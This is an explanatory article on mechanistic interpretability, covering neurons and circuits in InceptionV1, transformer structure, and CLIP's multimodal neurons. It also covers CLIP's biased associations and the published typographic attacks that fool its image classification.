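# Circuits in transformers and multimodal neurons: reading the internals of neural networks

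## What are neurons, features and circuits?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining the network's parts. The field exists because engineers don't write a neural network line by line. They choose a structure and a goal, and an automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does well at the goal. This produces a working program but no explanation of how it works. Chris Olah led much of the early research on this problem, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) likened the finished numbers to a compiled binary, the form of a program that a processor can run but a person can't read. Unlike ordinary software, a trained network never had source code, so researchers try to reconstruct something that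 could serve as its source code.

Olah's earlier essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) explains why feeding a network many inputs and recording what it does is not enough to understand it. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of pixels or words, so no sample comes close to covering them. The network's parameters are a finite description that covers every input, but this helps only if people can learn to read it.

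### A neuron, worked by hand

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds one constant (the bias) and passes the total through a nonlinearity, which is a simple function whose graph is not a straight line. With three inputs:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Let f be ReLU, a common nonlinearity that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let the inputs be 2, 1 and 3, the weights 0.5, −1 and 1, and the bias −0.5. The total is 1 − 1 + 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, which is positive, so the neuron outputs 2.5. If the second input rises from 1 to 4, the total drops to −0.5 and the output is zero. The second input has a negative weight, so it inhibits the neuron, while the other two excite it.

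A neuron's output is called its activation, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is high. A layer is a set of neurons that operate in parallel, usually on the output of the previous layer. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would reduce to one large weighted sum, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything new.

Training sets the weights. An algorithm measures the network's error on a batch of examples, works out which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes all those changes, and repeats the process many times. Nobody assigns a job to any neuron, so if one ends up responding to wheels, it is a result of these error-reducing changes.

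Networks for images usually use convolution. The weights from one neuron to another form a small grid, say 5 by 5, and the network applies the same grid at every position in the image. This creates a copy of the neuron at each position, and researchers count all the copies as one neuron, also called a channel. Because the weights form a grid, a neuron's response can depend on where something appears as well as whether it appears.

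### The outline of a transformer

Most language models have a different structure, called the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through many layers of two alternating kinds, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running sum at each position, called the residual stream. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers.

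Suppose the text so far is "Marie Curie was born in". An attention head can carry information about "Curie" forward to the position of "in", where MLP layers can process it. At the end, the model converts the last position's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. These depend only on the differences between logits, so if the logit for "Warsaw" is 2 higher than the logit for "Paris", the model gives "Warsaw" about 7.4 times the probability.

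A transformer's neurons are in its MLP layers, and each of these layers typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" for a single unit in the middle of an MLP layer, whose output is one number. In many recent models that number is the product of two weighted sums, one of which has first gone through a nonlinearity. Such a neuron can have a large negative output as well as a large positive one.

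### "Zoom In" and its three claims

The circuits approach began with InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. It has around 10,000 neurons, few enough that a group of people could conceivably go through them one at a time. A team based mainly at OpenAI attempted this in a series of short articles in the online journal Distill. In the opening essay, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed three claims that they called speculative. They modeled these on the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

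**Features.** A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Neural networks consist of features, which people can study and understand. Each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. In the simplest case, it corresponds to a single neuron.

The team's best evidence came from curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds to one orientation, so if a researcher slowly rotates a picture that excites one detector, that detector's activation fades and the detector for the next orientation starts to fire. InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. The team had not expected these neurons and suspects they help find the edges of objects against a blurred background.

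"Feature" is still hard to define. In his 2022 essay, Olah considers several definitions and finds fault with most of them. Defining features as whatever humans can name excludes those that humans don't understand, and defining them as any function of the input makes "car or cat" as good a feature as "car". Olah leans towards defining them as "the independent units" into which a network's activations divide, but admits that this is fuzzy.

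**Circuits.** A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that carries out one identifiable piece of computation. People can study circuits as well as individual features.

The essay's car detector, for example, is a neuron in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1 that takes input from neurons in earlier layers that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. It works like the three-input neuron above, except that each weight is now a grid of weights. The window detector's positive weights are towards the top of its grid, and the wheel detector's are towards the bottom. A picture with windows above wheels therefore produces a large total, and the neuron fires. If the wheels are above the windows, neither lines up with its positive weights.

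A researcher can't interpret the weight between unit 237 in one layer and unit 447 in the next without knowing what the two units detect. If the first detects windows and the second detects cars, the researcher can see how the network uses windows to detect cars. But this explanation of the car detector depends on having correctly interpreted the window, body and wheel detectors that feed into it. When a listener raised this in 2023, Olah replied that researchers can check those detectors in the same way, one layer at a time back to the pixels, and that it is a lot of work.

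Olah and colleagues also reported that the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Nick Cammarata, the essay's second author, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this was a misreading. The correction does not change the essay's account of how windows and wheels combine to drive the car detector.

The **universality** claim is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. The evidence for it was thin, and the team called it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and the fine-versus-smooth detectors in four image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet), and some low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. All of these are simple features from early layers. If the claim is false, work on circuits could continue, but researchers would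 have to start again with each new model and would probably study only the few that matter most to society.

According to Olah's slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with coverage near 80 percent in the early layers. Most of the unexplained neurons were in the later layers, so *Zoom In*'s claim that the typical neuron is understandable was partly a prediction about those layers.

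### Three tools and their blind spots

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of images or texts through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. These inputs, called dataset examples, show how it behaves on real data and can reveal that it also responds to something nobody suspected.

A neuron's top examples don't show which of their shared features makes it fire. One InceptionV1 neuron had top examples full of dog heads, but Olah pointed out that the same pictures would turn up for a snout detector, or for a detector of some fur texture found only on heads. The top examples also depend on the dataset. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list among the standard complaints about neurons that their explanations change with the dataset.

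The strongest examples also don't show what a neuron responds to weakly. Cammarata describes a language-model neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, on stories of other voyages and on steam engines and other technology of the period. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would call it a *Titanic* neuron and miss the rest. Sampling from the whole range of activations avoids this, though the resulting label is usually less tidy.

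Feature visualization makes an input instead of searching for one. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start with an image of random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjust the pixels to raise it, and repeat. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more, which is a kind of causal evidence that dataset examples can't provide. For the dog-head neuron, the procedure produced a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly like a head, which counts against the snout-only and fur-only readings.

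On its own, though, the procedure mostly produces high-frequency noise that activates the neuron but doesn't look like anything in a photograph. Researchers suppress the noise with constraints, such as shifting and rotating the image slightly between steps. Stronger constraints make the image look more natural, but they also make it harder to tell which parts of it come from the neuron and which from the constraints.

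A single visualization can also mislead by showing only part of what a neuron detects. One image suggested that a neuron detected the top of a dog's head. When the team generated several images that had to differ from each other, some had no eyes, but all had fur. The dataset examples were consistent with a fur detector, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The method also requires changing the input in tiny steps, which is possible with pixels but not with words. For language models, Tigges and colleagues instead had AI agents write text, which produced stronger activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

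Both of these tools show what makes a neuron fire, but not what the rest of the network does with the result. To find that out, researchers use ablation, which means switching a component off, usually by setting its activation to zero, and running the network again. When the InceptionV1 team removed a detector for heads and necks facing right, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right, which showed that the classification depended on that neuron.

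If changing a component changes the output, the component mattered on those inputs, but this doesn't show what it computed. An unchanged output is even harder to interpret, because other neurons may be doing the same job. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

Ablation can also test how much weak activations matter. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in one large language model, and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. This makes it more reasonable to focus on strong activations in that model, but not necessarily in others. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss and found that models in Google's Gemma 3 family had to keep between 21.5 and 37.9 percent of their neurons on each token.

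A more demanding test is to rebuild the circuit. *Curve Circuits* (2021) explains how InceptionV1 detects curves, then tests the explanation by setting the weights of a new network by hand, with no training. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in hundreds of neurons over five layers. The artificial detectors approximated the trained ones across a range of curve sizes and orientations. This is about as strong as evidence for a circuit gets, although the original network also has many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues could not explain.

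A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make weights much harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

### From images to language, 2020–2021

*Zoom In* appeared on March 10, 2020, and the Distill series ran until April 2021. In March 2021 OpenAI announced that CLIP, a model it had released two months earlier to match images with captions, contained neurons that respond to a concept whether it is photographed, drawn or written out. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) gives the full account.

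In December 2021, a team at Anthropic that included Olah applied the circuits approach to transformers. Elhage and colleagues began with very small models of at most two layers and left out the MLP layers, so the research that had started with neurons first turned to attention heads in language models. They wrote that they had made much less progress with MLP layers and called this a major weakness of the work.

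## Which neurons in CLIP respond to both pictures and words?

OpenAI trained CLIP's image side and text side together to match captions to pictures. All the neurons that Goh and colleagues described in March 2021 are on the image side, which receives only pixels, so a neuron there can respond to the word "spider" only if the word is visible in the picture. "Multimodal" here means only that a neuron fires for photographs of a thing, drawings of it and pictures of its written name.

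### How CLIP learned from captions

The image side of the models in the study is a ResNet, a convolutional network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The text side is a transformer with 12 layers. Each side turns what it receives into a vector, and CLIP scores a picture I and a caption T by the cosine similarity of their vectors:

similarity = (I · T) / (|I| × |T|)

The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

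Radford, Kim and colleagues describe CLIP's training method in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The method is contrastive, meaning that the model learns by comparing right captions with wrong ones. Suppose a batch contains three pictures and their captions. There are nine ways to pair a picture with a caption, and three of them are right. Training raises the similarity of those three pairs and lowers that of the other six. For each picture, the model multiplies its three similarities by a scaling factor and applies a softmax, and the loss is small if most of the probability goes to the true caption. It then does the same for each caption across the three pictures. The scaling factor can reach 100, so small differences in similarity can produce large differences in probability. At that maximum, if the true caption has a similarity of 0.30 and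 a wrong one has 0.25, their scaled scores are 30 and 25, and the true caption gets about 148 times the probability of the wrong one.

The real batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes over a billion possible pairings. In a batch that large, the right caption for a photograph of a politician at a microphone will often compete with captions about other people at microphones. Detecting which man is speaking lets the model pick out the right caption when detecting "a man giving a speech" isn't enough.

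The choice of data had a similar effect. OpenAI collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet by searching for captions that contained any of 500,000 terms. The terms included every word that appears at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and the titles of its more popular articles. InceptionV1 had learned from 1,000 categories, all common nouns, whereas CLIP's captions also named celebrities, cities, holidays, brands and superheroes.

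### Why the image side can read

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, a task nobody had set it. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) traces the ability to captions that repeat words visible in the picture. If the caption for a photograph of a shop sign includes the shop's name, an image encoder that can recognize the name can easily match the photograph to its caption.

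The ability is patchy. Radford and colleagues turned sentences into pictures of text and trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image vectors to sort them by sentiment. It was right 80.5 percent of the time, about as good as a basic method that works from the words themselves. On handwritten digits, CLIP without extra training scored 88.4 percent, and a simple classifier working from raw pixels beat it with 92.5. (These figures come from a larger CLIP model with a transformer as its image side.)

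Goh and colleagues suggest that the same neuron responds to a word and to the thing it names because training aligns CLIP's image side with its text side. Language models tend to learn abstract topics, such as a country or an emotion. If the text side represents a caption by its topics, the image side has to produce matching topics from pixels, and both a photograph and a printed word can be evidence for a topic. An earlier version of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to predict captions word by word instead of contrastively, gave the team some support for this. Its features looked much the same, which suggests that the captions matter more than the contrastive method.

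### The neurons of the last layer

Goh and colleagues studied the final convolutional layer of four CLIP models. They worked mostly on the mid-sized RN50x4, which takes roughly four times the computation of a standard ResNet-50 and has 2,560 neurons in that layer. They had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest models and could not say why.

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the first multimodal neuron while looking through dataset examples. Neuron 244 of RN50x4 fires for people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of the character, real spiders and the word "spider". It also responds to other heroes and villains from the comics and films. By contrast, a person detector in InceptionV1 fires for photographs of faces but hardly at all for drawings or text. In 2005, neuroscientists had reported cells in the human brain that respond to a similar range of inputs,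 and OpenAI's team took the name "multimodal neuron" from that comparison.

To survey the rest of the layer, the team looked at three things for each neuron: its feature visualization, its top dataset examples, and the English words that excited it most when rendered as images. These are some of the neurons they described:

| Neuron | Pictures that excite it | Written words that excite it |
|---|---|---|
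| Yellow | the colour | "yellow", "banana", "lemon" |
| Happiness | smiles | "joy" |
| Surprise | shocked faces, even mostly covered ones | "OMG!" |
| Mental illness | sad or stressed faces and drugs, more weakly | "depression", "anxiety", "therapy" |
| LGBT | rainbows, the Pride flag | "LGBT" |

The team sorted the neurons into families by hand. The largest families respond to people, regions of the world, emotions, religions, holidays, brands, fictional universes and art styles. Other neurons respond to age and gender, to times of day or historical periods, and to the number of copies of a thing in the picture. One neuron responds to signs of digital alteration.

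Some neurons in the layer are much less abstract. A few respond to spelling. One of them fires for words ending in "-ing" and for strings a few letters away from that. The team suspects these neurons help with words the model can't fully recognize. A "positivity" neuron responds to "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", even though OpenAI filtered the captions to be in English. But the team found no case in which the model connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. Chinese or Arabic writing excites the neuron for the corresponding region, but no more specific neuron.

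To see how typical the tidy examples are, the team examined a sample of 50 neurons. They judged 38 (76 percent) to be interpretable. Another 9 (18 percent) were polysemantic, though each of the things they responded to made sense, and 3 (6 percent) remained unexplained. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the interpretable share is wide, from 64 to 88 percent.

That figure is about whether a person could make sense of a neuron, and a neuron can be easy to understand without being multimodal. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* reports a separate claim by Goh that a majority of CLIP's neurons are multimodal, but the check of 50 neurons didn't measure that. The check also covered only one layer of CLIP models with a ResNet. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) examined a CLIP model that processes images with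 a transformer and found neurons that corresponded to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars.

### Drawing one side of a neuron at a time

Ordinary feature visualization works badly on a neuron like the Spider-Man one because several quite different things, which the team called facets, activate it. The resulting image either jumbles the facets together or shows only one.

Goh and colleagues therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the image towards a theme that the researcher picks, such as faces, text, logos or architecture. They first collect pictures on the theme and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, to tell them apart from ordinary pictures. The probe uses the activations of an earlier layer. Then they search for the image x that maximizes

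f(g(x)) + w · (g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of activations at the earlier layer, f computes the neuron's activation from that list, and w holds the probe's weights. The first term is the usual goal of making the neuron fire. In the second term, ∇f(g(x)) measures how strongly each earlier activation affects the neuron, and ⊙ multiplies g(x) by this gradient entry by entry. The product is roughly each earlier activation's contribution to the neuron, so the term is large if the biggest contributions are typical of the theme.

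A simpler formula, f(g(x)) + w · g(x), would reward anything that fits the theme, even if it has no effect on the neuron. The team tried it and got much worse pictures. With the better formula, the "face" version of an emotion neuron shows a recognizable expression, such as wide-eyed shock. The researcher has asked for a face, so getting one is weak evidence, but which face appears is informative.

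### The Trump neuron

Donald Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. OpenAI collected the training data in 2019, and the researchers guess that data from 2016 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron.

To find out what the Trump neuron responds to across its whole range, researchers ran images through CLIP and divided the neuron's activations into equal steps, from the most negative to the most positive. They drew a fixed number of images from each step, about 650 in all. Someone then sorted the images into categories by hand without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The researchers used these labels to plot how likely each category is at a given activation.

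The plot shows the neuron's activations in standard deviations. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90 percent of the images were related to Trump, including photographs, caricatures, effigies and campaign hats. The activations of these neurons thin out much more slowly than a bell curve, so very high values are rare but do occur, whereas on a bell curve a value of 30 standard deviations would be practically impossible. The team sometimes had to go through millions of images to fill the outermost steps.

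The plot can't show how many pictures of Trump the neuron fails to respond to, because their activations would be near zero, where ordinary images vastly outnumber them. To check this, the team searched Google Images for public figures giving a speech at a microphone, removed photographs in which the face wasn't clear, and measured the neuron's median activation for each person. Trump's photographs activated the neuron most. Those of Mike Pence, his vice president, and Steve Bannon, his former strategist, activated it more weakly. The neuron's response roughly follows how closely people associate someone with Trump.

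Some images pushed the neuron's activation strongly negative, including pictures of the musicians Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the team chose twenty more before looking at their activations. Most of these produced activations between about −3 and −6 standard deviations.

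These negative values are totals from before the ReLU sets them to zero, so the later parts of CLIP can't use this neuron to distinguish a picture of King from any other picture that doesn't activate it. The values still show what counts as evidence against Trump under the neuron's weights. That evidence can lower the neuron's output when a picture also contains something that activates it.

### When weak activations mean something else

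The Trump neuron's weaker activations look like a milder form of its strong ones, but for a neuron the team labelled East Africa, the weaker activations differ in kind from the strong ones. The label is loose, since the country name that activates this neuron most is "Ghana", which is in West Africa. When the team sorted more than 400 images by the same method, the strongest activations came from flags, country names, maps, television networks and mobile phone companies. Most of the images that produced medium activations showed people of African descent.

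Goh and colleagues think the reason is how common each kind of evidence is. Any photograph of a person gives some hint about ethnicity, but only a weak hint about where it was taken. Flags are rare but close to conclusive evidence of location. Since medium activations are far more frequent than strong ones, most of the neuron's activations are responses to what people look like. The top examples don't show these responses, which matter most for questions of bias.

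Outside tests suggest that the problem is widespread. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how well people can predict a neuron's behaviour from examples. Participants saw the nine images that excited a neuron most and the nine that excited it least, then picked which of two new images would excite it more. When the new images were also extremes, participants were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, across nine models including a CLIP model based on ResNet-50. When the new images came from slightly less extreme activations, at the 99th percentile, performance dropped sharply on that CLIP model and on a plain ResNet-50. It fell almost to chance when participants had only feature visualizations to go on.

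Zimmermann and colleagues also found that the later layers of CLIP, which Goh and colleagues studied, were easier to understand than the early ones.

Even the 80 percent score is probably too high. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test but replaced the images that activated the neuron most with images from the middle of the ranking, which provide almost no information about the neuron. People still scored 60.0 percent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, above the 50 percent expected from guessing, apparently by working out what the neuron does not respond to.

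Colin and colleagues then designed a harder test, in which participants click on the part of a new picture where they expect a feature to appear. On a scale where chance is 50, a transformer version of CLIP scored 79.7, and a model of the same size trained on labelled categories scored 86. The test used features that a second network had extracted from the activations, so it isn't direct evidence about single neurons. But the result is evidence against the idea that learning from captions makes a model easier to interpret in general.

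### Neurons for places

Region neurons respond to the names of countries and cities, and to local architecture, clothing, wildlife, public figures and faces. Many also fire for the corresponding part of an unlabelled world map. The regions range in size from the Northern Hemisphere, whose neuron responds to moose and conifers, to the US West Coast.

Goh and colleagues estimated the number of regional neurons from the five written words that activated each neuron most. In RN50x4, all five words were explicitly geographic for 64 of the 2,560 neurons, or 2.5 percent. The share was between 2 and 4 percent in the other CLIP models. This strict count misses neurons whose words only imply a place, such as a Canada neuron that responds to "hockey". After checking how many regional neurons had fewer than five geographic words, the team estimated the share at about 4 percent conservatively and 8 percent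 generously. The estimates differ mostly because it isn't obvious which neurons count as regional. An entrepreneurship neuron, for example, fires weakly for California on a map.

Region neurons cover some parts of the world better than others. RN50x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa. The team had feared there would be fewer, since the model was trained on English captions. But they estimate that only about 4 percent of its region neurons concern Africa, which has around 15 percent of the world's people. The amount of data doesn't fully explain which neurons form. Every model had a neuron for Australia, while some had none for the United Kingdom and seemed to cover it with a Europe neuron. The team guesses that Australia gets its own neuron because it is both a country and a continent, so it doesn't belong to a larger group that a single neuron could cover.

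### Biased associations

Some neurons link groups of people with unrelated or insulting things. One fires for pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Afraid", and also for "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". OpenAI listed others in its announcement: a Middle East neuron associated with terrorism, an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

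Among thousands of neurons, a few could look bad by accident, so Goh and colleagues also ran a check that didn't depend on picking a neuron. They rendered words as black text on a white background, ran the pictures through the image side and recorded the activations of the whole layer. From each result they subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. Without that step, almost any two words look alike. "Terrorism" and "Muslim", for example, have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, mostly because both are black text on white. After the subtraction, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" still had a similarity of 0.52, and only words containing "terror" were closer to "Terrorist".

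The association is a property of the layer, and whether it leads to biased behaviour depends on how the rest of CLIP uses it. A neuron for a sensitive topic isn't always harmful. For example, the team found a "toxic" neuron that responds to hate speech, and pointed out that it could help match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it.

OpenAI gave two different views, neither accompanied by an experiment, of how hard such associations would be to remove. In *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you* (Kahn, 2021), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that a relatively small number of extra training examples could break them. In its own announcement, the company said it expected them to remain even if developers trained the model further for a particular use.

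### What has no neuron

CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it can recognize. It represents them with combinations of neurons, often ones for related subjects. For example, the Trump neuron responds more weakly to Pence, and that response is part of how CLIP represents Pence. A list of neurons is therefore a poor guide to what CLIP can recognize.

San Francisco is the clearest example. Members of the OpenAI team ran their personal photographs through CLIP and noticed that it could often identify the ones taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood.

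OpenAI looked for a San Francisco neuron in CLIP and didn't find one. It also couldn't break the model's answer down into neurons for simpler ideas such as "California" and "city". OpenAI guessed that the information lies in a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated arrangement.

CLIP can estimate where some photographs were taken. Radford and colleagues tested a CLIP model on a standard set of photographs by matching each one to the most similar of a million pictures with known locations. This placed 32.9 percent of the photographs within 25 kilometres of the correct location.

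A later study of CLIP models that use a transformer for images supports the idea that such knowledge can be represented outside single neurons. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) searched a large pool of written descriptions for the few that best accounted for how each attention head's output varied from picture to picture. For one head, the top descriptions were nearly all places, including Seoul, Cyprus and Rio de Janeiro. Other heads specialized in colours, shapes or counting. RN50x4 has a different structure, so these results don't show where it represents San Francisco, but it could do so in a similar way.

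Even a neuron with a clear label can have more than one effect. In CLIP's ResNet models, the last convolutional layer feeds a single attention layer, whose heads combine the positions in the picture into one vector. Bu and Gandelsman (2025) followed each neuron's output through each head separately in RN50x16, a larger relative of RN50x4, in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*. One neuron responds to butterflies in general, but its path through one particular head matters most for pictures of clothing with butterflies on it.

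They also tested how much this splitting matters. Replacing each neuron's total contribution with its best approximation along a single direction lowered the model's accuracy at classifying images from 70.7 to 66.9 percent. Doing the same for each combination of neuron and head left accuracy at 70.7 percent. So a single label fits the combinations better than it fits whole neurons, although some combinations still respond to unrelated things.

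## How does CLIP use these neurons, and how do written labels fool it?

Researchers can study how CLIP's neurons contribute to its answers by building a very small classifier on top of them and seeing which neurons it relies on.

Goh and colleagues built a classifier from CLIP's neurons for ImageNet, a standard test in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The classifier scored each category with a weighted sum of the neurons, and training forced most of the weights to zero, leaving an average of three neurons per category. Its top five guesses included the right category 56.4 percent of the time, which is poor by modern standards but far above the 0.5 percent expected from random guessing.

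With so few weights, the team could look at all of them. Bird neurons counted as evidence for bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, and a string-instrument neuron counted as evidence for guitars, cellos and even plectrums. The groups roughly matched the hierarchy behind ImageNet's categories, although nobody had given CLIP that hierarchy. An underwater neuron supported a less conventional group of water-related categories.

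But the researchers fitted these weights themselves. Their result shows that a few neurons carry enough information to identify many objects, but CLIP may not use the same few when it matches a picture with a caption.

### How a caption becomes a set of weights

CLIP can sort pictures without a fitted classifier. A user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. To find out what each neuron contributes to the choice, Goh and colleagues approximated the score as

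logit = (x_imgᵀ W x_text) / (|x_img| × |x_text|)

Here x_img is the list of activations in the last convolutional layer, x_text is the text side's vector for the caption, and W is a fixed matrix of weights. Multiplying W by x_text gives one weight per neuron, so each caption acts as a small classifier.

Suppose there were only three neurons, for smiling, grumpy and relaxed faces, and the caption "I feel bored" gave them weights of −1, 2 and 2. Before the division, a picture with activations of 0, 1 and 2 would score 6, and one with 3, 0 and 1 would score −1.

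The formula doesn't account for where things are in the picture, although CLIP's final attention layer gives some positions more weight than others, depending on the picture. This omission makes no difference if all positions have the same activations, but in real photographs the activations vary. The team called the approximation "somewhat extreme" but thought it captured the right structure, partly because similar expressions appear inside transformers.

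The team also used the formula in reverse, picking a neuron and searching for the text that would match it best. For a neuron that responds to shocked faces, the search produced mostly gibberish that began with "omg!". The team chose the published examples by hand from 28.

### Bored = relaxed + grumpy

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons. To see how CLIP handles the rest, Goh and colleagues put a list of emotion words into sentences such as "i am feeling bored" and calculated each sentence's weights. They then fitted a sparse model to find the few neurons that best distinguish each word from the others. Some of the results were:

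- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- jealous = success + grumpy
- surprised = celebration + shock
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick

These equations are tidier than the raw output because the team removed neurons that respond to bigrams (pairs of letters or words). The equations also list only what sets one emotion apart from the others, so they aren't complete definitions.

Because the formula is approximate, the team checked the equations on CLIP itself. They ran a blank image through the image side, raised the activation of the top neuron in each equation, and found that the score for the emotion word went up. This is causal evidence that the neuron can raise CLIP's score for the word. But the test covered only one neuron per equation, and it doesn't show whether activating the relaxed and grumpy neurons together would make CLIP choose "bored" over, say, "tired".

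Some of the components are objects, such as lightning for "powerful". More troublingly, "accepted" draws on the LGBT neuron, "confident" on a neuron for overweight people and "pressured" on one for Asian culture. If the formula is roughly right, a picture that activates the Asian-culture neuron gets a higher score for "I feel pressured" whatever the person's expression. So in these cases, CLIP's biased associations probably affect how it ranks captions.

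### Typographic attacks

If the same neuron responds to a thing and to its written name, writing the name on something else should confuse CLIP. Radford suggested testing this, so the team put false labels on common household items. CLIP often identified the items as what was written on the labels. The team called this a typographic attack.

OpenAI described a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. CLIP classified a photograph of a dog as a piggy bank when dollar signs were written across it. In another example, the classifier's top guess for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5 percent. After the researchers added the word "pizza" to the photograph in eight places, "pizza" got 83.7 percent and "Chihuahua" got 1.5 percent.

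To measure how often this works, Goh and colleagues added text to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the same eight positions and lettering style each time. Without the text, the classifier identified 74.2 percent of the photographs correctly. They counted an attack as successful if the intended wrong category became the classifier's top guess, and they excluded photographs already in that category.

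| Text added | Intended wrong category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Elsewhere in the article, the team reports a highest success rate of 97 percent, slightly above the figure for "trash". These words were among the most effective the team could find, so an average word would do worse.

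The classifier in this test was a linear probe fitted to photographs, so it never used the text side of CLIP or the words "waste container". The word "trash" could fool it only by producing activations like those of a picture of a bin. The word "meow" made the probe classify almost half of the photographs as Siamese cats, even though no category has that name. Both results suggest that CLIP's image side connects words with their meanings, not just their spellings.

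Typographic attacks succeeded about as often as adversarial patches, which are stickers that an attacker optimizes on a computer to fool an image classifier, though the patch results came from a different model. A typographic attack needs only pen and paper and no access to the model.

The team compared the effect with the Stroop test, in which people name the colour a word is printed in. People are slower and make more mistakes when the word names a different colour, such as "green" printed in blue. CLIP can't take longer over a harder picture, and it had a very high error rate on this task.

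*Language-biased image classification* (2022) adapts a related experiment in which people name pictures that have words printed on them. The paper raises the possibility that the printed word biases CLIP whether or not its meaning relates to the picture.

### Do the neurons cause the mistakes?

Goh and colleagues found the "trash", "meow" and dollar-sign attacks by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text. These attacks worked, which is some evidence that the neurons matter. But the team found other attacks, including "pizza", "rifle" and "shark", just by trying short category names. Writing on a picture also changes many activations at once, so a successful attack doesn't show which of them caused the error. A direct test would be to write "trash" on a photograph, switch off the waste-container neuron and see whether the attack fails, but the article reports no such test.

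Even ablation could mislead if other neurons do the same job, as Gandelsman and colleagues found in CLIP models whose image encoder is a transformer. They instead measured how much each neuron affects the output through later attention heads, and found that each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2 percent of images.

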